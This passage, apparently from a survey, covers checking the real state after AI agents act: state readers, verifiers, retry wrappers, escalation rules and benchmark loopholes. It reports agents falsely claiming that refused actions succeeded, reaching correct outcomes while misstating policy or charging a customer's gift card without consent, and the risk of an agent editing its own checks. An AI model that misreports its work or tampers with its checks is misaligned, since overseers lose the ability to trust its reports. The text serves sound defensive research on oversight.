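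False messages didn't cause all of these failures, since the agents also failed about 44% of tasks on the normal sites. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* also reports that agents accepted a misleading success in 443 of 636 failures on tasks that required finding the right target among decoys. A program assigned that label whenever the agent ended the run with a required change missing and its last reasoning contained a word such as "saved" or "done". In these 443 runs, the agent therefore wrongly believed it had finished, but the website didn't necessarily display a false message each time.

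People coped better than the agents with the modified sites. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt, while the agents' rates on the full set fell by 18 to 28 percentage points.

Reading the page again may not be enough, because some facts never appear on it. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that shows a total of 1,240. The cell may contain a formula that adds up the column or a typed number, and the two look identical until another cell in the column changes.

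Yang and colleagues express this with a function f that turns a stored state s into a screenshot f(s). Suppose that two states, s₁ and s₂, produce the same screenshot:

f(s₁) = f(s₂)

If states s₁ and s₂ produce the same screenshot but the postcondition holds only in s₁, any check that uses only the screenshot must give both states the same verdict. Unless that verdict is "unknown", it will be wrong for one of them. A better vision model can't solve this. In a spreadsheet, the agent could click on a cell to display its formula, but if the spreadsheet is large, it's easier to read the file.

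### Reading stored data instead of the screen

StateAct's main agent works through code by default, reading and editing files and application data directly. A second agent uses the screen, but the main agent passes it a task only when it finds no other way. This happened in 28 of 108 tasks on the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0. When the main agent declares a task finished, a separate checker inspects the saved result. The checker receives the user's instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's account of what it did.

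In one case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The checker read the calendar's own data and found only eight. A file in the downloads folder contained all 14, so a check that accepted any file containing the events would have passed.

With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct fully completed 26.9% of the tasks, compared with 20.6% when the same model worked from screenshots. The average score with partial credit rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. The gain in full completions is only about seven of the 108 tasks, so its size is uncertain. Without its checker, StateAct fully completed 23.1% of the tasks, so the checker contributed some of the gain.

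But the checker still accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Yang and colleagues classify only 14 of these 68 as errors it should have caught, such as a file saved in the wrong place. Most of the others contained wrong values. The checker had no independent source for the correct values, so it read the same documents as the agent and tended to make the same mistake. It did sometimes catch a wrong value. In a list of 40 sales contacts, it found one whose status came from an outdated record, because a newer email contradicted that status.

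VeriCUA combines several kinds of evidence and weights them differently. It distinguishes persistent evidence, such as a file or a database row, which remains when the application closes, from volatile evidence, such as text on the screen, which may disappear. A requirement counts as met only if at least one persistent source confirms it, and as unmet only if two separate reads contradict it. Otherwise, the result is unknown. The verifier can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not to confirm anything. The harness records the application's data before the run so the verifier can tell a new file from an old one.

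Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge model that saw only the record of the run, and with scripts that a model wrote for each task. In the table, accuracy is the share of verdicts that matched the benchmark's own check.

| Environment | Judge model: accuracy / miss rate | Generated script: accuracy / miss rate | VeriCUA: accuracy / miss rate | VeriCUA undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 78.4% / 15.4% | 82.4% / 16.9% | 90.5% / 7.7% | 18% |
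| Desktop computer | 73.4% / 27.9% | 75.9% / 25.9% | 79.5% / 13.9% | 22% |
| Scientific software | 71.6% / 24.8% | 76.9% / 21.7% | 86.4% / 5.4% | 30% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the false reports of completion. Its miss rate is low partly because it leaves some runs undecided, and the comparison counts those as failures. On the desktop tasks, it confirmed 71.3% of the successful runs, fewer than the judge model (75.0%) or the scripts (78.1%). A company that asked a person about every unconfirmed run would get the lower miss rate but make more requests.

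In an experiment on the phone tasks, the verifier decided more cases and confirmed more of the successful runs when it could read files and databases as well as the screen. Its miss rate stayed the same. Every additional correct decision relied on a file or on the application's stored data.

For some tasks, the screen is the right place to check the result. If a user asks for a chart with labels that don't overlap, the file may contain every label and still produce an unreadable chart. Yang and colleagues also use the screen for values that exist only there and for dialog boxes that code can't operate.

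### Changes made by other people and programs

Other people and programs may change the data while an agent works. This matters especially if the agent waits for approval, because the facts behind its decision can change before the agent acts. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ATR that determines which changes matter.

In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund for a defective item. The agent may refund up to £100, nobody has yet refunded the item, and the proposal is waiting for approval. Many databases give each record a version number that increases with every change. From this number alone, the harness can tell that the record has changed, but not whether the refund is still justified. ATR therefore stores the conditions the refund depends on and retests those affected by the change.

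| Change while the refund is waiting | Effect on the conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None | REFRESH: update the name and continue |
| The refund limit falls from £100 to £90 | £80 is still within the limit | KEEP: continue |
| Somebody corrects the record to show no defect | The reason for the refund is gone | REPLAN: reconsider the task |
| The refund limit falls from £100 to £50 | £80 is over the limit | BLOCK: don't issue the refund |
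| Another worker issues the refund | The item already has a refund | BLOCK: don't issue the refund |

In 210,000 simulated runs, ATR gave the intended outcome every time. A system that reconsidered the task after any change also prevented all the wrong actions, but it interrupted all 84,000 runs in which the original action was still right. The 210,000 runs repeated just 15 cases. The developers wrote the conditions for these cases, and no language model was involved. The runs show that the program follows its rules, but not how well anyone could write such rules for a real company.

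The rules need to be complete. When Lyu and colleagues randomly removed the link between a fact and the decision that depended on it in 10% of unsafe cases, ATR allowed 9.97% of the unsafe actions.

The state can also change between the check and the action. To guard against this, the harness can send the version number it checked with the refund call, and the database rejects the call if that number is out of date. This protects only the records whose versions the database compares. Lyu and colleagues lowered the refund limit just after the check. All 100 refunds went through when the database compared only the order's version, but it rejected all 100 when it also compared the refund policy's version.

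ATR works before an action. After an action, the state diff also includes other people's changes, which can cause a false alarm. The harness could ignore changes unrelated to the refund, but it would then miss a name the agent had changed by mistake. It's safer to record who made each change and apply the frame condition only to changes the agent may have caused.

Some tools report outside changes as they happen. According to Anthropic's *Hooks guide*, its coding agent Claude Code can run a program the user chooses whenever another process or an editor modifies a configuration file.

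### Who does the reading

The agent itself can read the state after acting, as VeriGUI does. This requires no extra software, and the agent already has the goal to compare the state with. But it may skip this check, as the agents on BreakingWeb often did despite their instructions.

A second model can read the state instead. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) split web tasks into smaller goals and had a model judge after each one whether the agent had achieved it. The judge saw the page's text and the agent's recent actions. With this method, nobody has to write a condition for every website, but the page's text can contain the same false message that misled the agent. StateAct's checker avoids this problem because it can open the stored data.

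The harness can also read the state with ordinary code. In Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex, developers can do this with hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed points in a session. Because the harness starts them, the checks don't depend on the agent to run them. Anthropic documents a PreToolUse event before each tool call and a PostToolUse event after it. The harness passes the hook a structured description of the event, and the hook can inspect the state and return a decision. For the returns period, one hook could save a copy of the settings file before an edit, and another could compare that copy with the edited file.

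Developers still have to choose the events carefully. According to Anthropic's documentation, PostToolUse runs after a tool completes successfully. A hook on this event would miss a refund call that timed out, which is when the shop most needs to read the state. little-loops' *Hooks reference*, a copy of Claude Code's documentation, lists a separate event for failed calls, PostToolUseFailure. A hook can also be limited to certain tools. One that runs only after the editing tools will miss a file the agent changes through the command line, so the developer should add a final check when the agent stops.

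armadillo's *Claude Code Hooks*, a summary of the documentation, describes the output of a hook that runs after a tool call as feedback only. To keep a false confirmation from reaching the customer, the shop would need another hook before the tool that sends the email.

According to OpenAI, Codex starts hooks for the same event at the same time. If one hook reformats a file after each edit while another checks it, the check may read a half-written file. Putting both steps in one program would be safer. Most Codex hooks also run only after someone has reviewed and trusted them, so a developer who adds a check should confirm that it's active. The agent should not be able to edit the files that define the hooks.

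Hooks can also involve a model. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* recommends this for decisions that need judgment.

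## From a failed check to a request for help

Suppose a hook reads the shop's database after the refund call and finds no refund for the lamp. The refund may still appear ten seconds later, so a manager who is asked for help every time this happens will waste hours on problems that resolve themselves. If the harness keeps retrying on its own instead, each attempt can do new damage. The developer has to decide in advance what the harness should do after a verdict of "fails" or "unknown", and when the automatic steps should end.

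### Seven ways to respond

| Response | In the shop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and read again | Look up the refund again after ten seconds | The customer waits longer |
| Retry | Send the same refund request again | The customer gets $80 |
| Repair | Correct a wrong order status | The diagnosis was wrong, so the correction adds an error |
| Undo | Reverse a refund for the kettle | The reversal fails or comes too late |
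| Replan | Offer store credit instead | The new plan leaves out a step that mattered |
| Stop | End the run | The task stays half finished |
| Ask | Send the case to a manager | The manager is busy and the customer waits |

Reading the state again changes nothing in the environment, so it's the natural response when a check returns "unknown". The other automatic responses depend on what the agent has already done.

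Repair is easiest when the agent has only produced a draft. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) describes a coding system that adds the feedback from each failed check to the model's next prompt and stays at the same step until the check passes or the attempts run out. On three programming tasks, this raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points for small models that could follow instructions, at 1.2 to 2.1 times the cost. The model can simply try again because rejected code does no harm, but after a wrong refund, the harness must first deal with the money that has already moved.

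Conductor is a program that runs multi-step workflows. Its documentation page *Failure semantics for AI agents* recommends preparing "compensation tasks" for effects that can't be undone. If the agent has emailed the customer about a refund that doesn't exist, a compensation task could send a correction. Compensation tasks are also actions, so they need checks too.

Replanning gives the agent the most freedom, but Ma, Li and colleagues found in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) that an improvised recovery can complete the task while dropping a protection that the original plan had.

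### Checking before a retry

A retry can fix a request that never arrived, but it can also repeat one that worked. To tell these cases apart, Mansoor and colleagues put a wrapper, a layer of ordinary code, around each tool. It works as follows:

1. The wrapper sends the action together with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request.
2. If the response reports success, the wrapper returns "success".
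3. If the response reports a definite failure, the wrapper returns "failure".
4. If the response is ambiguous, as a timeout is, the wrapper waits and then runs the check.
5. If the postcondition is true, the wrapper returns "success". If the answer is unknown, it begins another round without resending anything. If the postcondition is false, it sends the action again with the same key and begins another round.
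6. When the permitted number of rounds runs out, the wrapper returns "failure".

One gap in the algorithm is in step 2, where the wrapper accepts a reported success without reading the state, so it misses a false "OK". A shop should run the check after every refund call, including those that report success.

If the last permitted round sends the action again, the published algorithm returns "failure" without checking the result of that retry, even though the refund may exist by then. Reading the state once more before step 6 would resolve many of these cases.

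Even with that correction, "failure" would cover two situations. The service may have refused the refund, or the wrapper may have run out of rounds before confirming whether the customer received the money. If the agent receives the same word for both, it may tell a customer who has already been refunded that there is no refund. When the outcome is unresolved, the wrapper could ask a person instead of reporting failure. Mansoor and colleagues mention human intervention only as a possible extension, in which the agent would weigh several signals before deciding whether to retry, wait, ask or stop.

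### Idempotency keys

A check can't make a retry completely safe. The payment service may still be processing the first request when the wrapper reads the database, finds nothing and sends a second. An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment. The service stores the key with the result of the first request, and if another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

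Mansoor and colleagues compute the key k from four values:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload holds the details of the request, such as order 1182, the lamp and $40. The timestamp bucket is a period of time, such as one hour, so an identical request on another day gets a new key.

The wrapper uses one key for all its own retries, but the agent may also make a fresh call. If it requests the refund at 10:59 and again at 11:01, the calls fall in different hourly buckets and get different keys, so the customer may be paid twice. If the order contained two identical lamps and both broke, two proper refunds within the same hour could share a key, and the service would pay only one. A key based on the particular item in the order would avoid both problems.

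An idempotency key can prevent a repeated action only if every attempt uses the same key. Conductor's documentation describes a worker program that sends an email and crashes before reporting that it has finished. Conductor then starts the task again, and the customer gets a second email. The documentation suggests using the task's ID as an idempotency key, but it also describes that ID as unique to each attempt, so an email service would treat the second attempt as a new request. The documentation also mentions a correlation ID, which would work if it stayed the same across attempts.

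Many services don't accept idempotency keys. With those services, the check still prevents most duplicates, but two requests that overlap in time can both take effect.

### What the experiment found

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulated environment with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. The agent had the two tasks described earlier, which were to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and to record an invoice. The simulator injected the four kinds of divergence between response and state at three frequency levels. For example, the probability of a timeout after the request had gone out was 5% at the low level and 35% at the high level.

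The plain agent retried after an error without checking. The other agent used the wrapper and retried each action at most once. Each agent ran 25 times on each of two tasks at each of three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs.

| Task and fault level | Success, plain agent | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, plain agent | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
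| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, the wrapper cut the number of runs with duplicates from 18 to 5 out of 25 on the customer task and from 19 to 5 on the invoice task. Both reductions were statistically significant. On the customer task, the reductions at the low and medium levels narrowly missed significance. The plain agent also had instructions to leave out idempotency keys, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the keys from that of the checks.

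The wrapper had 100% success on the customer task even though a fifth of the high-fault runs had repeated effects. The written postcondition doesn't count the welcome messages.

A separate experiment compared three versions of the agent on the customer task at the medium fault level. The plain version succeeded in about 58% of runs and had a duplicate rate of about 42%. A version that checked but never retried had rates of about 80% and 20%, and the full wrapper about 72% and 28%. The two rates add up to 100% for each version, so this experiment apparently did count a duplicate as a failure, and its figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

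Mansoor and colleagues conclude that the check produced most of the benefit. In their simulator, an ambiguous response often followed an action that had worked, so there was little for a retry to fix. Retries would help more with a service that frequently loses requests before processing them. But if the shop's payment service resembles the simulator, the harness could check, read the state again and then ask a person, and lose little by never retrying.

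The version without retries still produced duplicates in about a fifth of its runs. Its wrapper never sent an action twice, so the model presumably called the tool again after the wrapper reported a failure. To prevent this, the harness would have to control the model's next call as well as its own retries.

### When the automatic attempts should end

A harness needs some rule for giving up. Four recent designs use different ones.

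In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed retry limit for each tool in a bank's customer-service agent. The harness moved to a final escalation phase after three retries of the tool that records a customer's identity check, and it restricted the agent to giving advice after four retries of a document search.

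Such limits exist because agents can get stuck. In one run without them, the small model Gemma-4 looked up the same customer by name 27 times and did nothing else. Of its 92 runs, 82 hit the overall step limit, and in each of those the agent made the same call at least five times.

The agent with retry limits nevertheless did worse than a plain one. Lim and colleagues compared the two on 97 banking tasks with five models and two ways of finding documents. The plain agent succeeded where the other failed 132 times, and the reverse happened 46 times. The agent with limits also usually cost more, and in some settings it repeated failing calls far more often. Its control program had five other features, including restrictions on the tools available in each phase, so the retry limits may have contributed little to these results. The limits also count failed calls, so a refund tool that always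 returns "OK" would never reach its limit. For state checking, the harness should count failed checks instead.

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes that an agent recover in a fixed order, first retrying the step, then changing its settings, then making a new plan. The harness records how far each step has come and rejects any attempt to skip ahead. This keeps an agent from retrying forever or throwing away a good plan because of a brief network error. It also makes the maximum delay easy to calculate. A step with a time limit of τ seconds and b retries can run for at most τ × (b + 1) seconds, so a 30-second limit and two retries give 90 seconds, plus any time spent waiting for a person.

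The drawback is that the harness must first try the remedies that take less effort, even when they obviously won't work. Wei lists a result that breaks its contract as a reason to change the step's settings, but the fixed order still requires a retry first. If the broken contract is a refund of $52 instead of $40, that retry could pay out another $52. Wei suggests tighter retry limits for actions with serious side effects. The proposal includes no experiments, so it doesn't measure how often the fixed order helps or hurts.

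A harness can also choose its response by the type of failure. Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, do this for robots:

| Failure | Initial response | Next response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can't find its target | Look again | Change the viewpoint |
| The robot makes no progress | Make a new local plan | Use a different skill |
| The action is unsafe | Stop safely | Hand over to a person |

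If the evidence is ambiguous, the robot usually looks again. Each kind of response has a budget, and so does the recovery as a whole. The harness can also block the robot from repeating a failed action without new evidence. When a budget runs out, the harness must escalate or end the task.

The budget counts only recovery actions that the harness has authorized. On one return trip, a four-legged robot temporarily stopped getting closer to its goal because its navigation software was rejecting routes that risked a collision. The software found another route by itself, so this used none of the budget.

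This approach avoids pointless retries, but someone has to list the failure types in advance, and a wrong classification leads to the wrong response. Wang and colleagues present real missions, including a warehouse inspection that took about four minutes. The missions show that the system can run, but not how its recovery rules compare with others.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies the strictest rule and ends the run as soon as a tool's result violates its postcondition. Before the agent calls any tool, a model writes a plan as a small program, and an automatic prover checks whether every path through it obeys the company's policies. The proof assumes that each tool behaves as its contract describes. If the refund tool breaks its contract, the proof no longer guarantees that the remaining steps obey the policies, which is why the run ends.

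Soteria treats a blocked call differently. If the agent proposes a call that would break a policy, the harness stops the call before it runs, so no tool has broken its contract and the plan remains valid. The agent then receives the reason for the block and the plan's remaining steps, and looks for another way to proceed.

Halting prevents further damage but can leave a task half finished, perhaps because of a fault that would have disappeared within seconds. In tests on 207 tasks with four models, Soteria let through no policy violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. It cost $0.80 per task, while the same model without safeguards cost $0.32. Little of this can be credited to the halting rule with confidence, because Soteria also blocks any call that would break the policies it is measured on, and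 He and colleagues didn't test halting separately.

The rules would handle the kettle refund very differently. With a fixed limit of three retries, the agent could send the wrong request three more times. Wei's order would require at least one retry before any other remedy. Under RegenHarness, a developer could define "wrong item" as a failure that goes directly to a person. Soteria would halt if the agent had asked for a lamp refund and the tool's result showed the kettle. But if the agent had asked for the kettle refund, the result would have satisfied the tool's contract, and only a policy rule could have stopped the call.

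For the shop, choosing the response by type of failure seems best, because the four lines of the refund check already sort the failures. If line 1 fails, the order has no refund, and one retry with the same idempotency key is reasonable. If line 2, 3 or 4 fails, there is a wrong refund, an extra refund or some other unwanted change, and the harness should stop and ask a human. If the verdict is unknown, the harness should keep rereading the state until its time limit and then ask.

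### When asking is worth the cost

None of these rules considers how much money is at stake, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's cost comparison for an unsure model can be adapted to a failed check. Let p be the probability that the next automatic step leaves a wrong state, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of asking a person. On average, continuing automatically loses p × L, so the harness should ask when

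p × L > c

Suppose p is 0.1 and asking costs c = $6 of a manager's time. For a $40 refund, the expected loss is 0.1 × $40 = $4, which is less than $6, so the harness should go on without asking. For a $4,000 refund, the expected loss is $400, so it should ask. The break-even refund is c / p = $60.

Here the shop can estimate p from its records instead of using the model's own estimate. If 20 of the last 200 retries left a wrong state, p is about 0.1.

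The value of p depends on the next step. Another read can hardly damage anything, so it nearly always makes sense to read again before asking a human. A retry without an idempotency key is much riskier, especially while the verdict is unknown.

Whether to ask also depends on how many attempts have failed. If the shop's records show that p rises to 0.2 after two failed retries, the expected loss on the $40 refund becomes $8, and asking is cheaper. A fixed retry limit is a rough substitute for this calculation, but it allows the same number of attempts for the $40 refund as for the $4,000 refund.

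The rule assumes that the manager always gets the case right. If the manager would leave the state wrong with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × L > c. With q = 0.05, the break-even loss doubles to $120. L is smaller if a later check would catch the error while it's still cheap to correct, and larger if the customer has already received a false message.

### Showing, instructing and enforcing

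Once the harness makes a decision, it has to make sure the agent follows it. It can show the model the verdict, such as "refund status unknown", or add an instruction, such as "do not send the refund again". It can also enforce the decision by blocking the refund tool.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compared these options in simulated purchasing projects. A user asked for steps out of order, canceled one, and sometimes mentioned a finished step without wanting it done again. The agent had to carry out each step at the right time and only once, unless the user explicitly ordered a repeat. One version of the agent had only the conversation. Each of the others also received an accurate checklist, an instruction at each turn, or an instruction backed by a gate that refused wrong actions. The table gives the share of ten-step projects that the agent completed without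 error.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

In one project, the checklist marked a step as done, and the agent acknowledged this but carried out the step again when the user mentioned it. A refund agent that did the same would pay twice despite having the correct record. Instructions helped more, but the models didn't always follow them. In a set of larger projects, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of the instructions not to carry out a step, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them. The gate's advantage over instructions is less certain for Qwen3-235B, because it depended on counting some refusals as actions when they quoted a step's code.

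The benefit was smaller on tau2-bench's airline tasks. The gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but just showing the model the same information raised it to 52%. The smaller Qwen model rarely attempted actions the gate would have refused, so the gate changed nothing.

Enforcement can also do harm. On PM-Bench, the agent has to recognize from ordinary text when to act on an earlier instruction. With the larger model, the agent scored 0.77 when shown the record and 0.70 to 0.72 with the gates. With the smaller model, it scored 0.55 with the strict gate, below the 0.63 it scored with the conversation alone. The strict gate refused about 22 choices per run, of which 17 were correct. It relied on a model's judgment of what the text meant, and that judgment was often wrong.

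Wrong records do similar damage. When the researchers corrupted the gate's record about twice per project, its success rate fell from 98% to 41%. A harness should therefore enforce only what it can establish reliably. It can safely block another lamp refund if a fresh read of the database shows that one already exists. When the decision depends on whether a customer's message asks for a new refund, the harness would do better to show the agent the record or ask a person.

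Where the check is enforced also matters. Lim and colleagues tested a bank agent that was supposed to verify a customer's identity before changing any data. Its control program enforced this by determining which phase the agent was in, but it sometimes got the phase wrong. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the agent made unauthorized changes in 4.4% of tasks, about the same as the plain agent's 4.3%. When the researchers instead blocked the tool calls until the identity check succeeded, none of the 467 changes was unauthorized, and the success rate stayed about the same.

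The harness also needs to notify an agent when it blocks an action. In the purchasing projects, the gate at first reported a refusal only at the next turn, so the smaller model told the user that 70 of its 86 refused actions were complete. A notice in the same turn eliminated these false reports. The gate could not pass a refusal on to a person, so the agent had no way around a mistaken refusal.

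In the shop, the harness should therefore send the request for help itself, with the failed condition and the values it read, and keep the refund and email tools blocked until somebody answers. It also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. By default, a Conductor task that waits for a person waits forever. A developer can set a time limit, after which the workflow fails, or have the program send a reminder after a few hours. Wei's design cancels the step when the time runs out. For a refund, a reminder to a second manager is better than a silent cancellation, because the customer may still be owed $40.

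## What the checks miss

Blocking the refund tool and sending a request to a manager protects the customer only if a check fails. If something went wrong but the check passes, no request goes out and the agent carries on. Misleading success pages and stale reads cause some of these misses, but the causes below would remain even if every read were accurate.

| Cause | Example in the shop | Best available remedy |
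|---|---|---|
| The agent also changed something else | The lamp refund is right, but the kettle's warranty is gone | Count records and compare the state diff with a list of permitted changes |
| The agent broke a rule on the way | The refund went out before the manager approved it | Check the record of calls and messages too |
| The agent left something out | The customer never got a return label | List the duties as they arise and test them at the end |
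| The agent had the wrong goal | The customer wanted a new lamp, not money | Ask before the first change |
| The effect is out of reach or comes later | A nightly job puts the broken lamp back in stock | Delay what can't be undone, and check again later |
| The agent changed the check | The agent edits the expected amount | Keep the check outside the agent's write access |

### Unrequested changes

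Mutation testing puts small deliberate errors into a working program to see whether its tests catch them, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues altered correct results to test their checks. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, applied this method to the checks of two agent benchmarks, using a correct run in place of the working program. Abrich edited the run, for example by dropping its last action, changing a value or repeating a write, then replayed it and let the benchmark's own check grade it. A separate program read the state to see whether the edit had caused the intended error, because some repeated actions do nothing. For example, liking the same song twice added no record.

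Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. The tests passed 39 of these runs. In 33 of those 39, the repeat added no record, so they don't count as misses. The tests missed duplicate records in the other six, which were all the variants of two templates.

One of these templates asks the agent to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, and the edited run sends one of them twice. The tests put the new requests into a dictionary with one entry per receiver, which merged the duplicate with the original. In the other template, the agent adds songs to a queue, and the tests compared sets of songs, which can't contain the same song twice. A refund check could easily have the same fault. If it collected refunds in a dictionary with one entry per item, two lamp refunds would become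 one entry, and line 3 would find exactly one.

The repair added one line to each template, requiring either exactly one new request per coworker who owed money or a queue longer by exactly the requested number of songs. With this line, the tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also still accepted 13 earlier runs by real agents that the original tests had passed. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked. The repaired tests missed this, as the original tests had, because the added line was written only to catch duplicates.

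In WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, the form check is meant to detect changes the task didn't request. It compares the requested fields with the saved record and relies on a script in the web page to detect edits to any other field. The script sets a flag in the page, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich filled in one extra field in each of 36 otherwise correct runs and called the check once after submission, it passed all 36.

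Calling the check after every field helped only partly. It caught the extra field in all 12 runs that filled it first. When the extra field was filled last, the check caught it in all four runs where it was a drop-down menu but missed it in all eight where it was a text field or a link to another record. This is probably because a browser reports a change in such a field only when the cursor leaves it, which here happened on the click that submitted the form. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the check rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. A harness should likewise keep its evidence of changes where the action can't erase it.

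Together, the two benchmarks rejected 252 of 261 runs with planted omissions or wrong values, and the other nine were harmless because the form already contained the requested value. The contrast partly reflects Abrich's choice of edits, which Abrich wrote by hand after reading the checks' source code. Because the edits are not a sample of agents' natural mistakes, the results don't show how often such checks miss errors. Also, 48 of the 84 planned pairs of WorkArena runs gave no usable result. Abrich discloses a commercial interest as the head of a company that develops automation software, including tools that check whether an action had its intended effect. The code and evidence are public, and a concurrent audit that Abrich cites found a similar pattern. The checks of three benchmarks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and all ten they missed were unrequested changes.

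Agents sometimes repeat a write even when no one has planted the error. Of 249 older AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 made the same call twice, though all 29 failed the tests anyway. Developers also use these tests as rewards when they train agents. Three published training methods use the dinner tasks, where an otherwise correct run with a duplicate request would get full reward, so the training wouldn't discourage duplicates.

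Sometimes it's unclear whether an extra change is a mistake. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a task where the agent must reply to a client's complaint by email. Four of 11 models also wrote a comment on the linked support ticket. A check for the reply alone passes, while a check against a list of authorized writes finds the comment, which some companies would welcome. The benchmark therefore also records whether an unauthorized change is visible outside the company. A shop could use this distinction to log an unexpected internal note but stop the agent after an unexpected payment or message.

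### Right result, wrong procedure

An agent can reach the correct final state and still break procedural rules, as in the tau2-bench runs that Xiao and colleagues examined. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call such a run a "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. Advani points out that a run can't be both a corrupt success and a false success, because a false success fails the state check.

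Cao and colleagues ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 then judged every conversation on six conditions, such as whether the agent described the company's policy correctly and respected the customer's wishes. About 27% of GPT-5's successes broke at least one condition, as did 78% of Mistral-Large-3's successes on the airline tasks. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged for breaking a condition and confirmed 124 of them.

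A stricter check of the final database would not have caught these runs, because the database already matched what the benchmark expected. The table groups the violations by type and shows where a harness could look for evidence of each.

| Violation | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 | Where evidence could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated the policy | 29.7% | 47.8% | 26.3% | Messages, compared with the policy |
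| Reported wrong data | 5.4% | 17.4% | 28.4% | Messages, compared with tool results |
| Acted or decided against the policy | 35.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% | Tool calls, their order, and offers in messages |
| Said one thing and did another | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.7% | Messages, compared with tool calls |
| Ignored a wish or question | 10.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% | The conversation |

The first two rows are errors in what the agent said. They make up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's, and none of them changes a customer's record. In one case, a customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the record, which showed a regular membership, but then transferred the case to a person with a summary that called the customer a Gold member. The database was correctly unchanged, but the person might have approved compensation because of the summary. If the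 harness had treated the summary as part of the state, a simple comparison with the membership record would have exposed the error.

Other violations don't show up in the final state. One customer wanted the refund from a flight change credited to a certificate. The tool rejected this, and the agent used the customer's gift card without asking. The benchmark's expected state also had the refund on the gift card, so the final state matched, and only the conversation shows that the customer hadn't agreed.

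Estimates of how often corrupt success occurs depend heavily on the rules. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) found that 151 of 164 runs that passed seven checks on the final state broke at least one rule about the agent's steps. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found violations in only 1 of 152 successful airline runs in one set and 10 of 189 in another. On those tasks, a forbidden write usually left the database in the wrong state, so the run failed anyway. On AgentDojo, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation.

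Many of the broken rules are also minor. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an agent that canceled the right two flight bookings. The paper's tool flagged the agent for writing to the customer while making a tool call, for remarking that the itinerary now made more sense, and for not looking at the bookings again after canceling them. Only the last could have hidden a failed cancellation. The range of 27% to 78% therefore doesn't measure the rate of serious harm, although some violations, such as the false Gold membership, are serious.

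The direct remedy is to test the steps as well. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) tests recorded runs for missing, reordered, repeated and forbidden steps, but somebody has to decide which sequences are acceptable. In its main example, the agent is only allowed to look up a product directly, so a run that searches the catalog first fails even though it returns the right description, while another company might allow the search.

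A harness can also guide the agent through the procedure while it works. An agent guided this way in *PolicyGuide* (2026) reached the right outcome and followed the right procedure in 56.2% of 160 telecom runs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary agent.

Checking the agent's steps against the final state works better than checking either alone. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) presents Sauron, a verifier that compares the two. Sauron detected 97% of deliberately faulty runs and flagged 2% of correct ones. Several other verifiers had access to the steps but missed conflicts between the steps and the final state. However, a verifier without access to the steps still scored 0.90 out of 1 on requirements about procedure, partly because some procedures leave evidence in the final state.

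A shop can make its refund procedure checkable by having its software record the steps as data. If every refund row contains the manager's approval number and the times of the approval and the refund, an ordinary check can test whether the approval came first. The payment system has to write those values, because an agent that fills them in itself could get them wrong.

### Actions the agent never takes

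A hook that runs after the refund tool can't detect that the agent never called the tool, but a final check can if somebody listed the refund as required. It's harder to catch duties that arise during the work and nobody listed.

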